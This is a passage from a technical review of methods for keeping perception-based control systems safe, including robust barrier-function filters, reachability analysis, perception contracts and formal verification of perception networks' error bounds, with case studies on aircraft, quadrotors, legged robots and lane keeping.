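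The check takes little compute, but it usually cannot confirm safety when the filter has to act. When the filter has to alter an input that was within the motors' limits, it makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition, so the condition holds with no margin and the check passes only if G is zero. In the running example G is 2ε|u|, so the check fails whenever the filter acts. The filter still keeps |x| ≤ 1 for every ε up to 0.71. At x = 1, the lowest possible reading is 1 − ε, and the filter responds to that reading with an input of −1/(1 − ε), which is stronger than the drift.

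The condition also requires a search for the worst state at every step. Rober and colleagues therefore train a small network to predict the extra margin the search would produce, then tune it on simulated runs, penalizing safety violations, departures from the nominal input and large margins. This neural version has no formal guarantee, because the predicted margin could be too small in situations unlike the training runs.

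### The August 2026 comparison

Rober and colleagues compared the filters in simulated obstacle avoidance, with 1,000 runs for each filter and error level. Each run had a constant error, drawn at random within a known bound. In the simpler task, a vehicle moving in the plane had to pass a round obstacle of radius 0.25 m and reach its goal within 20 seconds. The two set-based filters were slow and often ran out of time. *GUARDIAN* also had collisions, but obstacle avoidance with two inputs violates its assumptions. The R-CBF filters allowed collisions at larger errors when their constants γ1 and γ2 were both 0.2, and were slow even at small errors when both were 1. A variant that adapts the constants as it runs had no collisions for position errors up to 0.2 m and some from 0.3 m on. Neither of the two new filters had a collision at any error level up to 0.5 m.

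The harder task used a quadrotor with 12 state components that also had to respect limits on altitude and tilt. At an error parameter of 0.30, the results were as follows:

| Filter | Unsafe runs | Runs out of time | Time to goal (s) | Computing time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBF | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 | 0.47 |
| R-CBF, constants 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 4.51 | 0.51 |
| R-CBF, constants 1 | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 | 0.59 |
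| R-CBF, adaptive | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 | 0.54 |
| Duality filter | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 | 45.28 |
| Drift-robust CBF | 0% | 0% | 4.58 | 2.27 |
| Neural version | 0% | 0% | 4.56 | 0.57 |

At an error parameter of 0.10, none of the robust filters had a collision, so differences in collisions appear only at larger errors. The duality filter's caution added only about a tenth of a second and lost only 2% of the runs. Its main drawback was computing time, since 45 ms per step allows only about 22 updates a second.

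Even with no collisions in 1,000 random runs, the true collision rate could be as high as about 0.3%, and random errors are milder than the worst case that a barrier argument has to cover. The comparison also leaves out MR-CBF filters, so it doesn't show how that method would have performed.

The researchers then tested the neural version on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, which had to walk past two obstacles using only its own estimate of its position. In earlier test runs the robot had underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. They tested each filter in ten trials from a row of starting points. The robot collided in three trials with the standard CBF and in none with the neural version.

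The collisions from the left happened because the false sideways position put the estimate on the far side of the first obstacle, so the filter corrected too little. Those from the right happened because the robot was further along its path than it had calculated when it reached the second obstacle. However, there were only ten trials, and the filter received an error bound set to cover both the added offset and the growing drift. All the filters in the simulations that use a bound also received a correct one. Finding such a bound when a network produces the estimate is a separate problem.

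### Estimators with memory

The filters so far treat the error bound as given, but many machines compute their estimate with an observer, a model that runs alongside the plant, predicts how the state moves, and corrects its prediction with each measurement. An observer with correction gain L multiplies the difference between measurement and prediction by L and adds the result to the estimate's rate of change. In the running example, if a sensor reports the state with an error of at most 0.2, the worst-case error of the estimate approaches 0.2·L/(L − 1), which is 0.3 for L = 3.

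This is worse than using the sensor directly, which is consistent with the earlier finding that memory does not help this system. An observer can still estimate quantities that no sensor measures, such as speed from a series of positions, and reduce a large initial uncertainty. If the estimate in the example is initially wrong by 0.5, the bound falls to 0.33 after one time unit.

Agrawal and Panagou designed the observer and safety filter together in *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*. Their method works with an observer whose initial error fades, leaving an error that depends only on the disturbances. It also works with any observer that has a known error bound, but under stricter conditions on the plant. Nanayakkara and colleagues explain that each element of Lg h must keep the same sign throughout the safe set and stay away from zero. A large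 enough input in the right direction then satisfies the barrier inequality for every state the system might be in. The running example with h = 1 − x² violates this condition because Lg h = −2x changes sign at the centre.

These methods, like the MR-CBF filter, need a ready-made barrier function. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* avoids this by combining observers with backup sets. As in the Segway work of Cosner and colleagues, the computer simulates a backup manoeuvre from the present estimate. It then surrounds the simulated path with a tube wide enough to contain the true one. A state estimate counts as safe if the whole tube stays within the limits and ends inside the backup set. From there the backup controller can always keep the true state safe within the motors' limits, so the filter can fall back on it whenever its optimisation problem has no solution.

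The tube starts with the width of the current error bound and widens over the prediction. In the running example it grows in proportion to eᵗ, so an error bound of 0.1 becomes 0.27 after one time unit and 0.74 after two. The prediction must therefore be short for an unstable plant. The paper also derives a tube that accounts for the observer's future corrections. This tube can be narrower if the backup controller makes neighbouring paths converge.

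The method also requires a known error bound inside the backup set. For a camera, the paper suggests placing the backup set where the surroundings are rich in visual features. Perception then needs to be good only in a few places where the machine can retreat, although the error bound everywhere else still determines how wide the tube is, and so how far the machine may go from the backup set.

The researchers tested the method in two simulations. In one, a vehicle with a limited input had to stay within 2 m of the origin using only noisy position measurements. The tubes were wide at first and narrowed as the observer's error bound shrank. In the other, a spacecraft had to keep its rate of rotation below 0.1 radians per second. It exceeded the limit with the ordinary backup filter but not with the new one. Both simulations used an exact model of motion, and for the spacecraft the researchers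 assumed how the error bound decays instead of deriving it.

### Keeping a safe input available

A filter that finds a safe input whenever one exists can still lead the system to a place where none exists. The guarantee of Tan and colleagues assumes that their optimisation problem has a solution at every reading. Nanayakkara and colleagues, who propose recursive CBFs, show a case where it does not. Their system has two state components, each known to within 0.5, and must stay outside an oval region around the origin. From several starting points, the duality filter steered the state into a zone where no single input was safe for every state within the error bounds.

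The zone lies around the line where Lg h changes sign, which also causes the trouble with the pillar. The paper adds a second barrier function that keeps the state away from this line. If the state starts where Lg h is positive, the new function is h2 = Lg h − c for a small constant c, and keeping h2 ≥ 0 keeps Lg h at or above c. In the example, the input changes h2 at the constant rate of 2, so a large enough positive input always satisfies both the new condition and the original one. The robot in effect commits to one side of the obstacle. If Lg h2 could also change sign, the designer would add a third function in the same way, and so on.

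In simulations with random estimation errors of up to 0.5, the state avoided both the forbidden region and the zone where no safe input exists. The theory holds for errors of any size, but only for systems with a single, unlimited input. The required input can grow in proportion to 1/c, so with c = 0.1 it may need to be ten times as large as the shortfall it has to make up. The controller must also know the sign of Lg h at the start, because the choice of side depends on it.

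The remedy does not apply to every barrier function either. In the running example, Lg h = −2x is positive to the left of the centre, so the second function would confine the state to the strip between −1 and −c/2. The original condition then requires pushes to the right near −1, and the new one requires pushes to the left near −c/2. The state again has a boundary on each side, and the two are now closer together.

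## Tolerated error sets found by reachability analysis and perception contracts

A single limit on the perception error has to suit the most sensitive state. In the running example dx/dt = x + u with u = −2x̂, that is the edge of the safe set, and the limit is 0.5. Other states allow much more. With a picture every 0.25 time units, as in the earlier example, the next state is 1.284x − 0.568x̂, and a short calculation gives the readings that keep it between −1 and 1:

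| State x | Safe readings x̂ | Tolerated error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.76 to 1.76 | −1.76 to 1.76 |
| 0.5 | −0.63 to 2.89 | −1.13 to 2.39 |
| 1 | 0.50 to 4.02 | −0.50 to 3.02 |

If every reading lies in the range tolerated at the current state, the system never leaves the safe set. An error of 1 near the centre exceeds the limit of 0.5 but is still safe there. No such formula exists for real machines, so several methods compute or approximate the tolerated readings.

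### The perception error as an opponent

Reachability analysis computes which states a system can reach, or from which states it can be forced to fail. In its Hamilton-Jacobi form, an imaginary opponent controls everything uncertain and tries to cause a failure. Lin and colleagues let this opponent choose the perception error and found that their taxiing controller could absorb 99.68% of the recorded errors.

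The method needs a function l(x) that is positive at acceptable states and zero or negative at failures, such as 1 − |x| in the running example. The value V(x, t) is the lowest l that the opponent can force between time t and a fixed end time T, starting from state x. If V is positive, no sequence of allowed errors causes a failure before T.

A computer finds V by working backwards on a grid of states. At time T, V equals l. One small step earlier, the computer tries the allowed errors at each grid point, looks up V at the states they lead to, and keeps the lowest value, or l(x) if that is lower still. As the steps shrink, this rule becomes the equation

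min{∂V/∂t + H, l − V} = 0, with V = l at time T.

The Hamiltonian H is the smallest value of ∇V · dx/dt over all allowed errors and disturbances. It measures how fast they can lower V.

In the running example with continuous readings and errors of up to 0.6, the worst error pushes the state towards 1.2. A system that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.94 after one time unit, so V is 0.06 and the starting state is safe for that period. All states within 0.65 of the centre are safe for one time unit, but none are safe for 1.8. Such a result therefore holds only for the stated period, which was 20 seconds for the taxiing aircraft.

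In the standard version of this game, the controller chooses its input knowing the true state. Adding the perception error to the disturbances would keep that assumption and make the controller look better than it is. Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the controller beforehand. The controller, camera and estimator then merge with the plant into one system whose only inputs are the error and the disturbance. Finding the best controller when the true state is unknown is a harder game, which they leave to future work.

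The hardest part is calculating H. The aircraft's turn rate is tan(a·p̂ + b·θ̂), where p̂ and θ̂ are the estimated position and heading and a and b are negative gains. The tangent rises steadily over the relevant range, so each worst-case error is at one end of its range, and the sign of one slope of V decides which end. The computation used 101 grid points for each of three state components, about a million in all, and took at most 2 seconds on a graphics card. It also produced the worst-case errors. With a large gain on the heading, for example, these errors made the aircraft appear aligned with the centreline while it drifted off the runway.

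This shortcut is not available for a neural controller. For the lunar rover, the researchers trained a network to imitate a planning algorithm and used the verification tool α,β-CROWN to bound the network's output over all readings possible at each state. The opponent may choose any input within these bounds, including some that no allowed error would produce. The result is therefore cautious but still valid. The grid over three state components and time had 100 million points. Bounding the controller took about 30 minutes, and computing V took another 20 seconds. The unsafe region was consistently larger for the network than for the planner, partly because the network imitates the planner imperfectly and partly because the bounds are loose.

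The same computation can turn a limit on error into a limit on time. The rover's position error grows while its headlights are off. The researchers marked every state that is unsafe even with perfect readings as a failure. For every other state, they calculated how long the rover can drive in the dark before the worst errors could bring it to a failure state. The rover stays safe if it switches its lights on by that time, and in simulations it switched them on only when necessary.

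They also compared their method with NNV 2.0, a verification toolbox that tracks a box or similar shape around all possible states. The toolbox makes the shape slightly too large at each step, and the excess accumulates. In a test with one obstacle and position errors of up to 0.5 m along each axis, the toolbox's unsafe region was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a period of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds.

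This precision requires a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state components. At 100 points per component, three components need a million points, six need a trillion, and twelve need 10²⁴. Lin and colleagues do not state a limit, but none of their systems has more than three state components, and they suggest learned approximations of V for larger systems. The grid spacing also limits accuracy. In the taxiing example, neighbouring points were 0.22 m apart, so the computed boundary can be off by a similar distance.

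### Building a contract for lane keeping

A perception contract has to contain the network's real readings and be tight enough to prove the system safe. Chiao Hsieh, Sayan Mitra and colleagues developed a way to balance these requirements in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*.

Their main example is a car whose network, LaneNet, finds the lane markings in each image. Further steps turn the markings into two readings: the distance d from the lane centre and the heading difference ψ between car and lane. The controller sets the steering angle to ψ + arctan(Kd/v), cut off at the steering limit, where K is a gain and v the speed. The method assumes that this controller is safe with perfect readings, and it builds the contract as follows:

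1. Sample many states and conditions, such as lighting and road surface, in a simulator. Run the perception system on the images and record its readings next to the true values.
2. Divide the range of states into pieces. In each piece, fit a linear function that predicts the average reading from the true value. This prediction becomes the centre of the contract's set.
3. Analyse the controller's program code to find which readings would lead to an unsafe state.
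4. Choose the largest set around the centre that contains none of these readings.
5. Put the contract in place of the camera and network, and check the whole loop with CBMC, a tool that checks C programs.
6. Count how many of the real readings fall inside the contract.

The contract is safe by construction, so the only uncertainty is whether the network satisfies it. The contract also allows for systematic bias, because its centre follows the network's average reading. Suppose a network in the running example reads 30% too high on average, with a scatter of up to 0.4 either way. At x = 1 its error can reach 0.7, which exceeds the limit of 0.5. But the contract's centre there is 1.3, and the largest safe set around it runs from 0.5 to 2.1. The network's readings lie between 0.9 and 1.7, so they satisfy the contract.

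For the car and a robot driving between rows of corn, more than 90% of readings fell inside the contract in some conditions. The share was highest with smaller pieces, a narrower range of conditions or a different safety requirement. In other regions the contract matched the network poorly. The researchers attribute this to their strong requirement, which had to hold again after every step, so a bad reading counts as unsafe even if the next few images would have corrected it.

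They also wanted engineers and auditors to be able to read the contract, and a linear formula with a range around it is easier to inspect than a network. Miao and colleagues report that Astorga and colleagues later used decision trees for the same purpose.

### Refining the contract and its conditions

The lane-keeping contracts covered a fixed range of conditions. If the network fails in part of that range, no contract over the whole range can both guarantee safety and hold for the network. *Refining Perception Contracts* therefore presents an algorithm, DaRePC, that searches for both the conditions and the contract.

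Here the contract for a state x is a ball of readings whose centre and radius both depend on x. Ordinary regression gives the centres. Quantile regression, which fits a curve that a chosen share of the data lies below, gives the radii. The user chooses what share of readings the contract should contain, a margin g and a small probability δ of being wrong. A standard inequality gives the number of samples needed, ln(1/δ)/(2g²), which is about 34,500 for g = 1% and δ = 0.1%.

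DaRePC starts with all initial states and the full range of conditions. It learns a contract, replaces the perception system with it, and computes a region that contains every state the system could reach at each moment. Three outcomes are possible:

- The region stays within the requirement, so the algorithm accepts these initial states.
- At some moment the region lies entirely outside the requirement. The algorithm then reports these initial states and conditions as a counterexample.
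- The region lies partly outside. The algorithm splits the initial states in two, removes the conditions in which the readings are furthest from the truth, learns a new contract and tries again.

The conditions narrow towards a nominal case, chosen by the user, in which the system is known to work from at least one initial state. The paper proves that the search ends if the contracts become exact as the conditions narrow and the system meets or misses its requirement by some margin, however small.

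The first case study is an aircraft that lands by camera. Its state has six components, three for position and one each for yaw, pitch and speed. A network finds known points on the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation gives the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that get smaller along the approach, or break off the landing. The researchers varied the ambient light, on a scale from 0.2 to 1.2, and the sun's angle relative to the runway, from −0.1 to 0.6 radians.

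After 12 rounds of refinement, DaRePC returned a contract that contained 92.4% of the sampled readings, together with a set of conditions in which any reading from the contract leads to a safe landing. It had removed most conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15, as well as a patch where ambient light was close to the nominal 1.0 but the sun stood at 0.25 to 0.4 radians (about 14 to 23 degrees). Glare there made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. The network worked with the sun at the same angle and ambient light between 0.4 and 0.6, because the sun made up for the missing light. Testing each factor separately could miss both effects.

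In simulation, all 30 landings in the accepted conditions met the requirement, and 8 of 10 in the rejected conditions failed. For a larger set of initial states, with heights of 100 to 140 m instead of 118 to 122 m, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 landings simulated from it failed.

In the 30 successful landings, about 98.6% of some 30,000 readings lay inside the contract, which leaves around 14 per landing outside it. The safety proof does not cover a landing with even one such reading. The successful landings therefore suggest that the system can tolerate more error than the contract allows, but they do not confirm the proof. The sampling formula is also slightly optimistic, because it assumes the contract was fixed before the samples were drawn, but DaRePC fits the contract to those same samples.

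The second case study is a drone that flies through a series of gates. Its state has 12 components. It estimates its position and yaw from camera images with a particle filter, which tracks many guesses at once and keeps those that best match the images. The researchers varied the fog and darkness, and the filter was so sensitive to these conditions that they lowered the target to 70% of readings.

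After 23 refinements, the contract contained 72.4% of the samples and was safe in a small range of conditions around clear, bright air. The drone's initial position could vary by only 2 cm along each axis. All 20 simulated flights within these conditions stayed inside the computed region, and 19 of 20 flights outside them failed.

Both case studies use simulators. The reachability tool can handle a state with 12 components because it bounds the motion from a limited set of starting states instead of gridding the whole state space. The safety results therefore hold only for the chosen starting states, and the network's guarantee holds only if the mix of states and conditions in use matches the mix in the samples.

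### Inverse contracts

A contract gives the possible readings for a known state. A controller has the opposite problem, because it knows the reading but not the state. Miao and colleagues define the preimage of a contract as the set of all states whose contract contains the given reading:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in M(x)}.

If the network conforms to the contract, the true state is always in this set. For the network that reads 30% too high with a scatter of 0.4, a reading of 0.9 means 1.3x lies between 0.5 and 1.3, so x lies between 0.38 and 1. If we knew only the overall error limit of 0.7, x could be as low as 0.2. A set-based safety filter can use the narrower range directly. Miao and colleagues use such sets to correct a car's distance readings while it drives.

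The preimage of a complicated contract is hard to calculate, so researchers often learn the inverse directly from data. The Gaussian process method that Sun and colleagues published in 2022 does this by assigning a set of likely true states to each reading. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a small neural network to learn the inverse and tested it on a real quadcopter.

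The quadcopter had to find a landing pad by camera. The network receives the quadcopter's state and the estimated position of the pad, and it returns an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. Its training objective penalises ellipsoids that miss the true position, and it also penalises large volumes because the network could otherwise succeed by returning an ellipsoid that covers the whole room.

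After training on 5,000 measurements, the ellipsoid missed the pad in a reported 0.19% of test cases. This figure is only a rough indication, because the paper mentions about 300 test measurements and a single miss in 300 would be 0.33%. It also applies only to the set-up used in training. Enlarging the camera's image buffer, which delayed the images, raised the miss rate step by step to 11%.

After each measurement, the quadcopter lands at the ellipsoid's centre if the ellipsoid fits inside a box of 10 by 10 by 5 cm. Otherwise, it flies towards the pad as far as the ellipsoid's surface and measures again. The quadcopter landed safely in all 10 trials with this procedure, whereas a version that relied on its first measurement failed in 9. A new measurement isn't guaranteed to be more accurate than the last, so the quadcopter might never land.

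### The weakest assumption

A perception contract starts from a particular network's readings, whereas the weakest assumption doesn't depend on the network and allows every pattern of readings that keeps the system safe. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* computes the weakest assumption for the TaxiNet aircraft after reducing the aircraft and its controller to a finite model.

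In the simplest version, the position is left of, near or right of the centreline, with boundaries at 2.7 m. The heading is left, straight or right, with boundaries at about 11.7°. This gives nine possible states and nine readings. For each reading, the controller goes straight, turns left or turns right. The model specifies the next state for every state and command, and it treats leaving the taxiway or turning too far as a failure.

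The researchers first checked the model with perfect readings, because a fault in the controller would otherwise show up as an impossible demand on the network. They found no failures. They then allowed any reading in any state and searched backwards from the failures. If some command leads directly from a state to failure, the readings that trigger it are forbidden in that state. If every command does, the state also counts as a failure and the search continues from it. The readings still allowed in each state form the weakest assumption about the network that keeps the system safe.

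For this model the result fits into a short table:

| True state | Safe commands | Allowed readings out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Near the centreline, heading straight | All | 9 |
| Left or right of it, heading straight | All except turning away from it | 6 |
| Near it, heading left or right | All except turning further the same way | 6 |
| Left of it heading left, or right of it heading right | Only turning back | 3 |

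The allowed readings include wrong ones. An aircraft on the right that is heading right must turn left, and the controller does so if the reading is "right, heading right", "right, heading straight" or "centre, heading right". In the paper's statistical model of the network, position and heading errors are independent. The model's error rates imply that the network identifies this state correctly 31% of the time but gives one of the three allowed readings 74% of the time. The other 26% of readings would still lead to a failure.

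Each row can serve as a specification for the network. A tester who knows the true state behind an image can check whether the network's reading is on the allowed list, rather than whether it is exactly right. The paper proves that the modelled system is safe if the network always passes this check. It also suggests training networks to this looser target, which could leave more freedom to get the critical cases right, but the researchers have not tried this. Their industrial partner uses the specifications to help write requirements for the network.

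A version of the assumption that refers only to the sequence of readings can run as a monitor on board, where the true state is unknown. In the deterministic model, the aircraft starts on the centreline, each reading determines a command, and each command determines the next state, so the monitor can work out the aircraft's state from the readings. If a reading is not allowed in that state, the monitor stops the system.

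A model checker confirmed that the system with the monitor never fails. It also showed that the probability of a stop approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The monitor therefore keeps the system safe by interrupting it, and someone still has to move an aircraft that has stopped on a taxiway.

The method also works with finer divisions of the position. With 101 position classes and three headings, which give 303 possible readings, the computation took 82 seconds. The resulting monitor had 301 states, so it is easy to run on board.

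The main weakness is the finite model. An aircraft that is 7.9 m to the right and heading 30° to the right falls in the class "right, heading right", where the table lists turning left as safe. On the real taxiway, as calculated earlier, it crosses the 8 m line within a twentieth of a second whatever it does. The guarantee covers the real aircraft only if every real movement matches some step in the model. A gust that pushes the aircraft into a different class would also leave the monitor tracking the wrong state.

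### What a network verifier receives

The three methods give a network verifier its condition on the outputs in different forms:

| Method | Condition on the reading | Largest system in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi analysis | One box of errors for all states, which may grow with time | 3 state components and time |
| Perception contract | A region for each state | 12 state components |
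| Weakest assumption | A list of allowed readings for each class of states | 2 state components in 303 classes |

Inverse contracts are not in the table because they give the controller a set of states and place no condition on the perception network. The proof must instead show that the set given by the learned inverse contains the true state.

A box of errors is the easiest condition to check, since it amounts to two linear inequalities for each output, but it doesn't account for how errors combine. For example, an aircraft 3 m to the right of the centreline and heading 12° to the right is just inside the class where it must turn left. If the position reads 0.4 m too low and the heading 0.4° too low, the reading becomes "centre, heading straight", and the controller wrongly goes straight. But if the heading is correct, the position can read 5.6 m too low without changing the command. A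 box that excludes the harmful combination would have to keep the position error below 0.4 m or the heading error below 0.4°, although either error alone could be much larger.

A contract with a region for each state avoids this loss, but the verifier has to handle infinitely many states. The usual solution is to divide the states into cells and allow only readings that are safe for every state in the cell. In the running example with pictures every 0.25 time units, the cell from 0.9 to 1 allows readings from 0.50 to 3.79, so using a cell loses little here.

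A different problem arises in the taxiing example, where the three readings on the allowed list form a non-convex, L-shaped region. The verifier has to show that each image's output lies in one arm or the other, so it may have to split the set of images and prove a different condition for each part.

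## Proving that a network's error stays within the bound

The control methods supply the condition that a network verifier checks on the outputs. In the running example, the smallest tolerable error from the MR-CBF formula is 0.112, so the reading in state x has to lie between x − 0.112 and x + 0.112. The verifier also needs the inputs, which are all the images the camera could produce in state x. Nobody can list these images, so every proof relies on an assumption instead. Engineers can assume a formula that turns states into images, or train a second network to do so. They can assume that the error behaves regularly near the training data. They can also start from the image the camera has just taken and assume that any disturbance to it is small.

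### Covering the states with tiles

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, assume a known observation process, a rule that gives every image possible in each state. Their algorithm, Tiler, has five steps:

1. Divide the states into small tiles.
2. For each tile, note the range of true values, from l to u.
3. Calculate a box of images that contains every image the camera could take from that tile. The box gives each pixel a lowest and a highest brightness.
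4. Use a network verifier to find a range, from l′ to u′, that contains the network's output for every image in the box.
5. Take the larger of u′ − l and u − l′ as the tile's error bound.

The largest bound over all tiles is a certified error bound for the whole set of states. Suppose a tile in the running example runs from 0.30 to 0.35, and the network's outputs for its box lie between 0.27 and 0.41. The output could be 0.41 when the true state is 0.30, so the tile's bound is 0.11, just inside the limit of 0.112. Even a perfect network, with outputs from 0.30 to 0.35, would have a bound of 0.05, the width of the tile. The tiles therefore have to be much narrower than the tolerable error.

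This method works even if an image can come from more than one state. If the states 0 and 0.4 produce the same image, the network gives the same reading for both, and that reading is wrong by at least 0.2 for one of them. The image lies in the boxes for the tiles of both states, so at least one of those tiles receives a bound of 0.2 or more.

### A road camera and a LiDAR scanner

The main test uses a simulated straight road with a centreline and two side lines. A network estimates the camera's sideways offset and viewing angle from a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels. Yang and Rinard suggest treating one length unit as roughly 5 cm. At that scale, the camera is 1 m above the road and its offset varies by up to 2 m to either side. Its angle varies by up to 60°.

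Each pixel takes the brightness of the point where its line of sight meets the road. As the camera moves within a tile, this point sweeps over a small patch of road, and the darkest and brightest points of the patch give the pixel's brightness range. This road's brightness changes only from side to side, so the computer only needs to find the leftmost and rightmost points of the patch.

The network consists of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. As long as no unit switches between these two modes, the network is linear. For each unit that might switch within the box, the verifier adds a variable that is either 0 or 1. It then solves a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The solution is the exact highest or lowest output over the box. Using tiles of 0.1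 units by 0.1° meant solving four problems for each of 960,000 tiles, which took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

| | Offset | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Proved bound for all states | 63 cm | 7.13° |
| Largest error found by sampling | 46 cm | 4.08° |
| Proved bound for the best 99% of states | 13 cm | 3.69° |

The network's true worst offset error therefore lies between 46 and 63 cm. Most tiles with a large bound also had large observed errors, so the large bounds there come mainly from the network's errors rather than from a loose proof. The network's error stays within 20 cm in more than 99% of states, but a controller that tolerates only 20 cm in every state could not rely on it, because forward invariance requires the error to stay within the limit in every state the system may reach. If the tolerable error varies with the state, engineers can compare it with the proved bound tile by tile.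 The paper does not connect the network to a controller, and its error thresholds come from the measured bounds.

Larger tiles mean fewer problems to solve, but each one is much harder because more of the network's units might switch, and above a width of 0.2 units the total computing time rises again. Yang and Rinard therefore start with tiles of 0.2 and split a tile into four only if its bound exceeds the threshold or the solver runs out of time. This proved the 99% thresholds for 99.7% of the states in 9 hours. A fixed width of 0.05 took 45.5 hours to reach the same share, and a fixed width of 0.2 reached only 85.2%.

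An onboard computer can also check whether a new image lies in any of the boxes. If it does not, the proof does not cover that image. The check accepted all 500 images from the modelled road and rejected all 500 with random pixel noise and all 500 from a wider road with a double centreline. Searching every box took about a second per image, but searching only the tiles near the network's reading took 0.04 seconds. The check cannot detect a change that leaves the image plausible. For example, if the road, its markings and the camera's height were all doubled, the picture would be the same but the true offset would be twice as large.

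A longer version of the paper uses the same method to verify a network that classifies a road sign as a square, triangle or circle from LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. The model adds Gaussian noise to each of the 1,024 beams. This noise has no upper limit, so no box can contain every possible measurement. Yang and Rinard widened each beam's range by five standard deviations on both sides, which captures more than 99.9% of measurements. Widening it by six would miss only about two in a million, but wider boxes make the proof harder.

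With 5,400 tiles per shape, the verifier proved the right answer for 96.9% of states. With 21,600 it reached 98.6%, but took almost ten hours. A binarised network, whose internal values can take only two levels, reached 98.3% in three minutes. In some of the remaining tiles, the misread inputs did not look like the sign, because the box contained measurements that no real sign would produce. Other misread inputs looked right to a person, which suggests a real weakness in the network. Because a class is either right or wrong, the result is a share of states rather than an error size, so it suits safety arguments about recognition but cannot be compared with ε.

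### One optimisation problem for sensor and network

Tiler's bound is larger than necessary because Tiler compares a range of outputs with a range of true values and because its boxes contain images that no camera position would produce. *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (Sidrane, Katz and colleagues, 2022) reduces both effects by putting the sensor model and the network into a single mixed-integer program. Its unknowns are the state, the sensor noise and the readings. The constraints tie each reading to the state that produced it, and the program maximises the difference between the true value and the network's estimate. For the tile from 0.30 to 0.35, a perfect network with noise-free readings would have a bound close to zero instead of 0.05.

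Sensor models usually contain squares, roots or sines, which a linear program cannot express. The method encloses each such function between two chains of straight line segments. For x² between 1 and 15, five segments below and four above keep the gap within 2% of the function's range. Every reading the real sensor can produce satisfies these looser constraints, so the result is still a valid upper bound on the network's error.

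Their main case is an aircraft fuel gauge. A small network estimates the mass of fuel from nine pressure sensors in the tank and three acceleration measurements. The state consists of the fuel mass, the aircraft's roll and pitch, and the air pressure. The height of the fuel at each sensor comes from a lookup table with 7,488 cells, so the researchers solved one program per cell, which took 1.5 hours on 148 processor cores.

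The proof covers noise of up to three standard deviations in each of the 12 readings. A single reading stays within that limit 99.73% of the time, but all 12 stay within it together only 96.81% of the time, so the proof does not cover about one set of readings in 31. A wider limit would cover more sets, but the bound would be looser and the computation would take longer.

Sidrane and colleagues compared their proved bound with random testing. They divided the range of fuel mass into bins and drew 63,000 random samples for each. The bound was much higher than the largest sampled error. They then ran the state and noise at which the solver had found its maximum through the exact sensor model, and the resulting errors almost reached the bound. The gap therefore arose mainly because the samples had missed the worst cases, not because the proof was too cautious.

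A rough calculation shows how random sampling can miss the worst error. If that error requires all 12 noise values to lie in the most harmful tenth of their ranges, a uniform random sample will hit it about once in 10¹² attempts. The largest observed error is therefore a poor substitute for a certified one when many independent disturbances act at once. In a simpler test, in which a robot locates itself in a room from two distance measurements, the sampled and proved errors were close.

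The fuel gauge's worst proved error was about 15%, and the proved error in most cells was between 5% and 10%. Sidrane and colleagues propose the whole distribution of these errors as a measure for regulators and suggest collecting more training data for the combination of roll and pitch where the error was largest. Whether 15% is acceptable depends on how the crew uses the gauge, which the study does not model.

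### A learned image generator

There is no formula for computing an image of an ordinary street from the state, so Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, train a second network, the generator, to do it. They connect its output to the input of the perception network and verify the two as a single network. The combined network has only as many inputs as the state has components, and its correct output is known for every state.

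In the test, the state is a car's distance from a lane marker and its angle to the marker. A driving simulator produced 10,000 images, which were cropped, converted to black and white, and shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. The perception network had to give the distance to within 0.25 m for every state in a cell of about 13 cm by 0.01 radians. The verification tool, dReal, can return a proof, a state at which the network fails, or no decision. It handles smooth units such as the hyperbolic tangent, which a mixed-integer linear program cannot represent exactly.

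Of the 400 cells, the tool proved 218 correct, found failures in 56 and left 126 undecided. The computation took 208 hours with up to five cells running at once. More computing time might settle the undecided cells, but the 56 failures would remain. If a controller needs the error to stay within 0.25 m in every one of these states, the network does not meet that requirement on the generated images. The failures were close to the marker at negative angles and about 3 m away at positive ones, so the engineers know where to look for the cause.

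A second experiment added a gap of varying width to the lane marker. The generator received an extra input to control the gap, which was learned from the images and is not part of the state. The verifier searched over this input as well. The verifier proved that the network's error stays within 0.5 m in 37% of the cells and found failures in 36%. The true distances ran only from 0.75 to 1 m, so a network that always returned 0.875 m would have passed everywhere. The failures therefore reflect poor training more than a strict bound.

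These proofs cover exactly the images the generator can produce. Those images scored 0.823 for similarity to the simulator's originals, where 1 means identical. How well such a model can stand in for a real camera is a separate problem.

### Enough training data near every state

Dean and colleagues avoid image models altogether. They assume that the error at a state x obeys

‖e(x)‖ ≤ Lγ + σ/√N(x),

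where N(x) is the number of training points within a distance γ of x. The constant L describes how quickly the error can grow with distance from a training point, and σ describes the noise in the training labels. More points average out the noise, but no number of points removes the term Lγ.

Requiring the right-hand side to be smaller than the tolerable error ε̄(x) gives the number of points needed:

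N(x) > σ²/(ε̄(x) − Lγ)².

In the running example, with a tolerable error of 0.112, L = 0.5, γ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, Lγ uses 0.025 of the tolerance and leaves 0.087 for the noise. The formula then requires about 33 points in every neighbourhood. Each neighbourhood is 0.1 wide and the safe set is 2 wide, so covering the set evenly takes about 660 points. With σ = 0.1, two points per neighbourhood would be enough.

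At the edge, where the tolerable error is 0.5, the formula requires only two points. Varying the density of the data according to the formula, as Dean and colleagues recommend, reduces the total from 660 to roughly 220.

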